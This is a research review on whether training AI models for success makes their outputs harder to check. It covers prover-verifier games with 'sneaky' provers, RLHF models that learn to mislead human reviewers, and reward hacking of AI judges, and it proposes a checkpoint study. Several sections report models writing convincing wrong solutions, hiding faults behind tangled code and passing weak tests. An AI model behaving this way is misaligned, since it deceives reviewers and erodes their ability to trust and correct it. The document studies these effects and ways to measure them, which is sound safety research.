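The reward compares several solutions to the same problem, written in the same role. If *V* is the verifier's raw score, which can be any number, let *V*′ be that score minus the average for the group. A solution suits its role if it is correct and the role is helpful, or incorrect and the role is sneaky. The reward *R* is:

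- *R* = *V*′ if the score is above average and the solution suits the role
- *R* = −*V*′ if the score is above average and the solution doesn't suit the role
- *R* = −1 if the score is average or below

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5:

| Solution | *V*′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incorrect, score 2** | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
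| **Correct, score 1** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Correct, score 0** | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| **Incorrect, score −1** | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A wrong solution that convinces the verifier is the worst outcome in the helpful role but the best in the sneaky role, where it becomes an example the next verifier can learn from.

Under another version of the reward, which put being correct or incorrect ahead of being convincing, the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. A tiny model could tell the styles apart, so a verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. Tests of human reviewers have the same problem when planted errors come with clues.

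Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. If provers can write anything, the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Real models don't meet these conditions, so the theorem helps explain why the game was designed this way but doesn't guarantee any training result.

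#### Results for people

Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier, and their errors became subtler. One early sneaky solution includes speculation about why a boy is selling lemonade. A later one miscalculates 1,150 square feet of wall divided by 400 square feet per gallon as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calls for four gallons of paint when three would be enough.

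People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end of training, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved substantially more problems. This is encouraging because the benefit carried over to people even though the training used only a small model as the verifier.

The verifier's size made a large difference. Training went similarly when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a verifier ten times smaller than the bottom of that range, training became unstable and produced repetitive nonsense. With one as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. A prover that matches the verifier in size may be able to predict its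 mistakes, though Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor training settings for these sizes.

They also warn that an earlier pilot study was flawed. Ten people had a minute per solution and judged the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could look like an effect of training. The finding that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is based on this pilot, as are the human results for the largest verifier. The paper's abstract reports the finding about sneaky solutions without the warning. The results for the helpful prover and for training on correctness alone come from the main test, which assigned solutions to people at random.

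### The legibility tax

The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

A tax of this kind can't be negative for an agent that already performs as well as possible, because requiring checkable answers only removes options. It can be zero if the agent can find a checkable version of every correct answer, but some tasks may not allow this. Kirchner and colleagues point out that people recognise faces easily but struggle to justify the result in words. They also imagine an AI system that writes a very fast sorting routine almost nobody can read. If the benchmark rewards speed, the highest-scoring code could well not be the most readable.

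Every school maths problem has a short solution that a person can follow, so a loss of 20 percentage points there almost certainly comes from the training method. Kirchner and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that they used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. A model may solve problems less well when its working also has to suit readers.

Kim and Lee therefore separated the two jobs. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator, which saw the correct answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

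| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | 9.6% |
| **Solver trained for correctness** | 57.0% |
| **Solver followed by translator** | 56.9% |
| **One model trained for both** | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have changed the accuracy. The experiment shows that a translator can learn to preserve answers, but nobody tested whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee say only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

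The 22.3% also probably overstates how much training one model for both hurts performance. The drop from 57.0% is far larger than the drop in the original experiment, and the models were small, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and 1.5 billion for the verifier. Kim and Lee note that the joint method gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of the drop.

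Yu and colleagues found another way to make reasoning more checkable while keeping accuracy about the same. They added their checkability measure to the reward for correct answers. To make sure the model wasn't just copying the question into its reasoning, they also scored the reasoning with any restatement of the question removed, and the score still improved.

Training the model first on a few worked explanations from a stronger one had a larger effect. On eight tasks where the reasoning had been almost useless to a reader, 512 explanations raised the checkability score from below 0.1 to about 0.75, and accuracy rose too. The explanations probably taught the model to solve the puzzles as well as to write clearly, so the gain in accuracy isn't necessarily due to clearer writing. Even so, the result doesn't fit a strict trade-off between accuracy and checkability.

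Comparisons of code quality between models do not show that training for success makes outputs harder to check. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found that maintainability rises with capability across thirteen current models, but maintainability is not the same as reviewability. There is also little evidence on whether improving one aspect of code quality affects others. Of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed, each on a technique for improving AI-written code, only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted.

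### What a rewritten justification shows

Kim and Lee's solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator had to write up those answers too. In their theoretical version of the game, a more convincing write-up gets a higher reward even when the answer is wrong. The version they trained reduces the reward for very convincing write-ups of wrong answers, but it gives a larger penalty to any write-up that the verifier rates as less convincing than average. The translator therefore never has an incentive to plainly expose the solver's mistake.

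A reader who can check every step of a rewritten maths solution can verify the answer, but can't tell from the rewrite whether the solver reasoned its way there or guessed.

Translation is harder to apply to software, because the code itself is the result. A translator could rewrite a 600-line patch as a short one, but the team would then have to merge the short version, and researchers would have to rerun the hidden tests on it. If the translator rewrites only the description, the code stays the same.

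Running the earlier test of explanations on both the solver's own outputs and the translated ones would show whether translation helps reviewers or only makes every output more persuasive.

### Rewarding reviewers' approval

An agent can win more approval in two ways. Let *q* be its task success, *k* the reviewers' catch rate and *o* their over-rejection rate. The share of outputs that reviewers approve is:

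approval = *q*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *k*)

If task success is 50%, the catch rate 60% and the over-rejection rate 10%, reviewers approve 65% of outputs. Raising task success to 60% or lowering the catch rate to 50% would each bring approval to 70%. Training that rewards approval gives both changes the same reward, so it will tend towards whichever is easier to learn.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model for success makes its outputs harder for people to check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model on scores from a second model that predicts people's ratings, because asking people to rate every attempt would cost too much.

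The study used two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge the program and could run their own tests. The reviewers saw work from before and after training without knowing which was which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

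The table shows how often reviewers accepted wrong answers, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Story questions** | Imitates judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Story questions** | Imitates chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programs** | Passes the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

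After the model was trained, reviewers' overall approval of its outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Reviewers put in no less effort on programs, where they spent slightly longer than before training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which were usually few and simple. In one case, the program the model wrote before training failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The program it wrote after training passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

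The programming task used the two easiest tests in place of reviewers, rather than a model that imitated people's ratings, because a pilot had found that people typically write two or three simple tests. So this result is as much about weak tests as about approval. That makes it more relevant to coding agents, since a developer who trains an agent on incomplete tests may get the same effect without a reviewer.

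Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the full set of tests for programs. Correctness improved, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than when the reward was a poor substitute for correctness. On programs, reviewers' confidence also became a better guide to whether their judgments were right.

#### Problems with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

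They then repeated the training for one of the two story rewards with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still didn't exploit the reward. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

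Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since real reviewers often can't read a long source either. That is true of many reviewers, but the original paper doesn't mention that the stories were shortened, and a developer would normally try to avoid training on questions whose answers can't be found.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so the measurements of what people accepted still stand. Whether ordinary training would produce such misleading answers is in doubt. The programming result is less affected, but about a third of the programming prompts were cut short, and a limit on the length of the model's programs may have encouraged dense code.

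#### Later experiments with AI judges

Later experiments used AI judges instead of people, which makes it easy to track the verdicts during training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school maths problems without showing its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on those judgements. Its approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

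Zhou then had other models judge the same answers. None of them had taken part in the training. These rates follow from the published figures:

| Judge | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Over-rejection before | Over-rejection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B (used in training)** | 35% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 43% | 23% | 5% | 7% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 24% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
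| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 52% | 43% | 25% | 35% |
| **Qwen, Gemma and Llama must all accept** | 56% | 45% | 25% | 36% |

Every judge's catch rate fell, including those of models from other companies, so the answers had become more convincing to judges in general. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded true correctness instead, approval didn't outpace accuracy, which agrees with the control experiment by Wen and colleagues.

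The effect was much smaller when the model could reason and was usually right, because it had few wrong answers to disguise. In the approval formula, approval can exceed task success by at most 1 − *q*. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks an agent often fails, where review also matters most.

The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it was only told to recalculate, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. A code reviewer might get some of the same benefit by writing down what the program should do in a few edge cases before opening the patch.

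In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a larger model on harder maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on. The model's accuracy peaked and then fell, although its reward kept rising. A developer without the correct answers would have seen only the rising reward.

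They then added a critic, which argued that each solution was wrong and received a higher reward when the judge agreed. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training rewarded true correctness. But the critic could also mislead the judge. It won almost every time by writing more, until the researchers limited the length of its criticisms.

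The evidence that rewarding approval hides faults is therefore strong for AI judges and weaker for people. The effect also depends on where the approval comes from. In the game designed by Kirchner and colleagues, the prover also needs a convincing solution, but its reward depends on the known answer too, so a convincing mistake counts against a prover in the helpful role.

### Measuring both properties during training

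None of these experiments had people review a coding agent's patches to a real project before and after training. A developer could do this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The cleanest design starts from one model and trains it in three ways:

- reward only the tests
- reward only approval from an AI reviewer
- reward the tests, and also reward patches on which reviewers reach the right verdict

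Each checkpoint attempts the same tasks, none of which appeared in training, and people then review the patches. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Checkpoint | Task success | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| **Tests only** | 70% | 55% | 15% |
| **Approval only** | 45% | 40% | 5% |
| **Tests and correct verdicts** | 68% | 72% | 10% |

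Here, rewarding only passing tests lets reviewability decline, and rewarding approval hides faults. In the last row, the agent gains almost as much success without becoming harder to review, so success and reviewability don't have to conflict. If that run had ended at 55% success, the method would have lost 15 points of success. This still wouldn't prove that the two inherently conflict, because a better method might have avoided the loss.

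Comparing checkpoints with the same task success also helps. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped their correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. If such a checkpoint had matched the game-trained model by solving 60% of the problems and being just as easy to judge, the game would have had no advantage over stopping early.

#### Comparing like with like

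As an agent improves, the mistakes it still makes come increasingly from hard tasks. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of faults on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones throughout training:

| Checkpoint | Faults on easy tasks | Faults on hard tasks | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40 | 40 | 60% |
| **Late** | 10 | 30 | 50% |

The catch rate falls by 10 points even though no patch has become harder to check. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A study of checkpoints can likewise compare real mistakes only on tasks that every checkpoint failed. It can also take tasks that every checkpoint solved, plant the same fault in each patch, and compare how often reviewers catch it.

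Testing reviewers on both planted faults and the agent's real mistakes helps explain a decline in how many they catch. If they miss more of the planted faults, the surrounding code or explanation has become harder to check. If they miss more of the real mistakes but catch as many planted faults as before, the agent's mistakes have probably become subtler.

The choice of statistic could also make an agent seem harder to judge as it gets better at its tasks. Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for perfect agreement. With a catch rate of 80% and an over-rejection rate of 20%, this correlation is 0.60 when half the outputs are correct but only 0.41 when 90% are. This effect can't explain the decline Kenton and colleagues saw after the peak, because accuracy was falling then, but it is another reason to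 report the two rates separately.

#### Keeping reviewers and faults out of training

The people who review the checkpoints shouldn't be the ones whose ratings trained the agent. Otherwise the study may only measure how well the agent has learned their habits. The same goes for AI reviewers, and Zhou's results show that using a different company's model isn't enough to rule out this problem.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that AI judges also tend to reject the same right answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, most of the other judges rejected it too in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with 16% to 36% for right answers that judge accepted. An outside AI reviewer can give an early warning at every checkpoint, but because AI judges share mistakes, people need to review at least the first and last.

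The study should also plant kinds of faults that weren't used in training. If training included thousands of reversed comparisons for an AI critic to find, the study should plant others, such as a missing requirement or a wrong time zone. The tests that label the patches should be stronger than those used for the reward, or the study will count patches that exploit weak tests as successes. Developers also shouldn't keep adjusting the training until the outside reviewers' results look good, because after enough adjustments those reviewers are in effect part of the training.

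Reviewers should also see the checkpoints' patches in random order, unlike in the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues.

The starting model and a middle and final checkpoint from each of the three runs make seven checkpoints. If people review 100 patches with planted faults and 100 correct ones from each checkpoint, spending up to ten minutes on each patch, the study takes at most 233 hours. It would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. Adding 40 real mistakes from each checkpoint raises the maximum to 280 hours.

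Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's checkpoints. They could compare successive released models instead, but these differ in size and training data as well as in reward, so a decline in how reviewable their outputs are would be hard to explain. Training a smaller open model in the three ways described above would show the cause more clearly, though the result might not hold for the largest agents.
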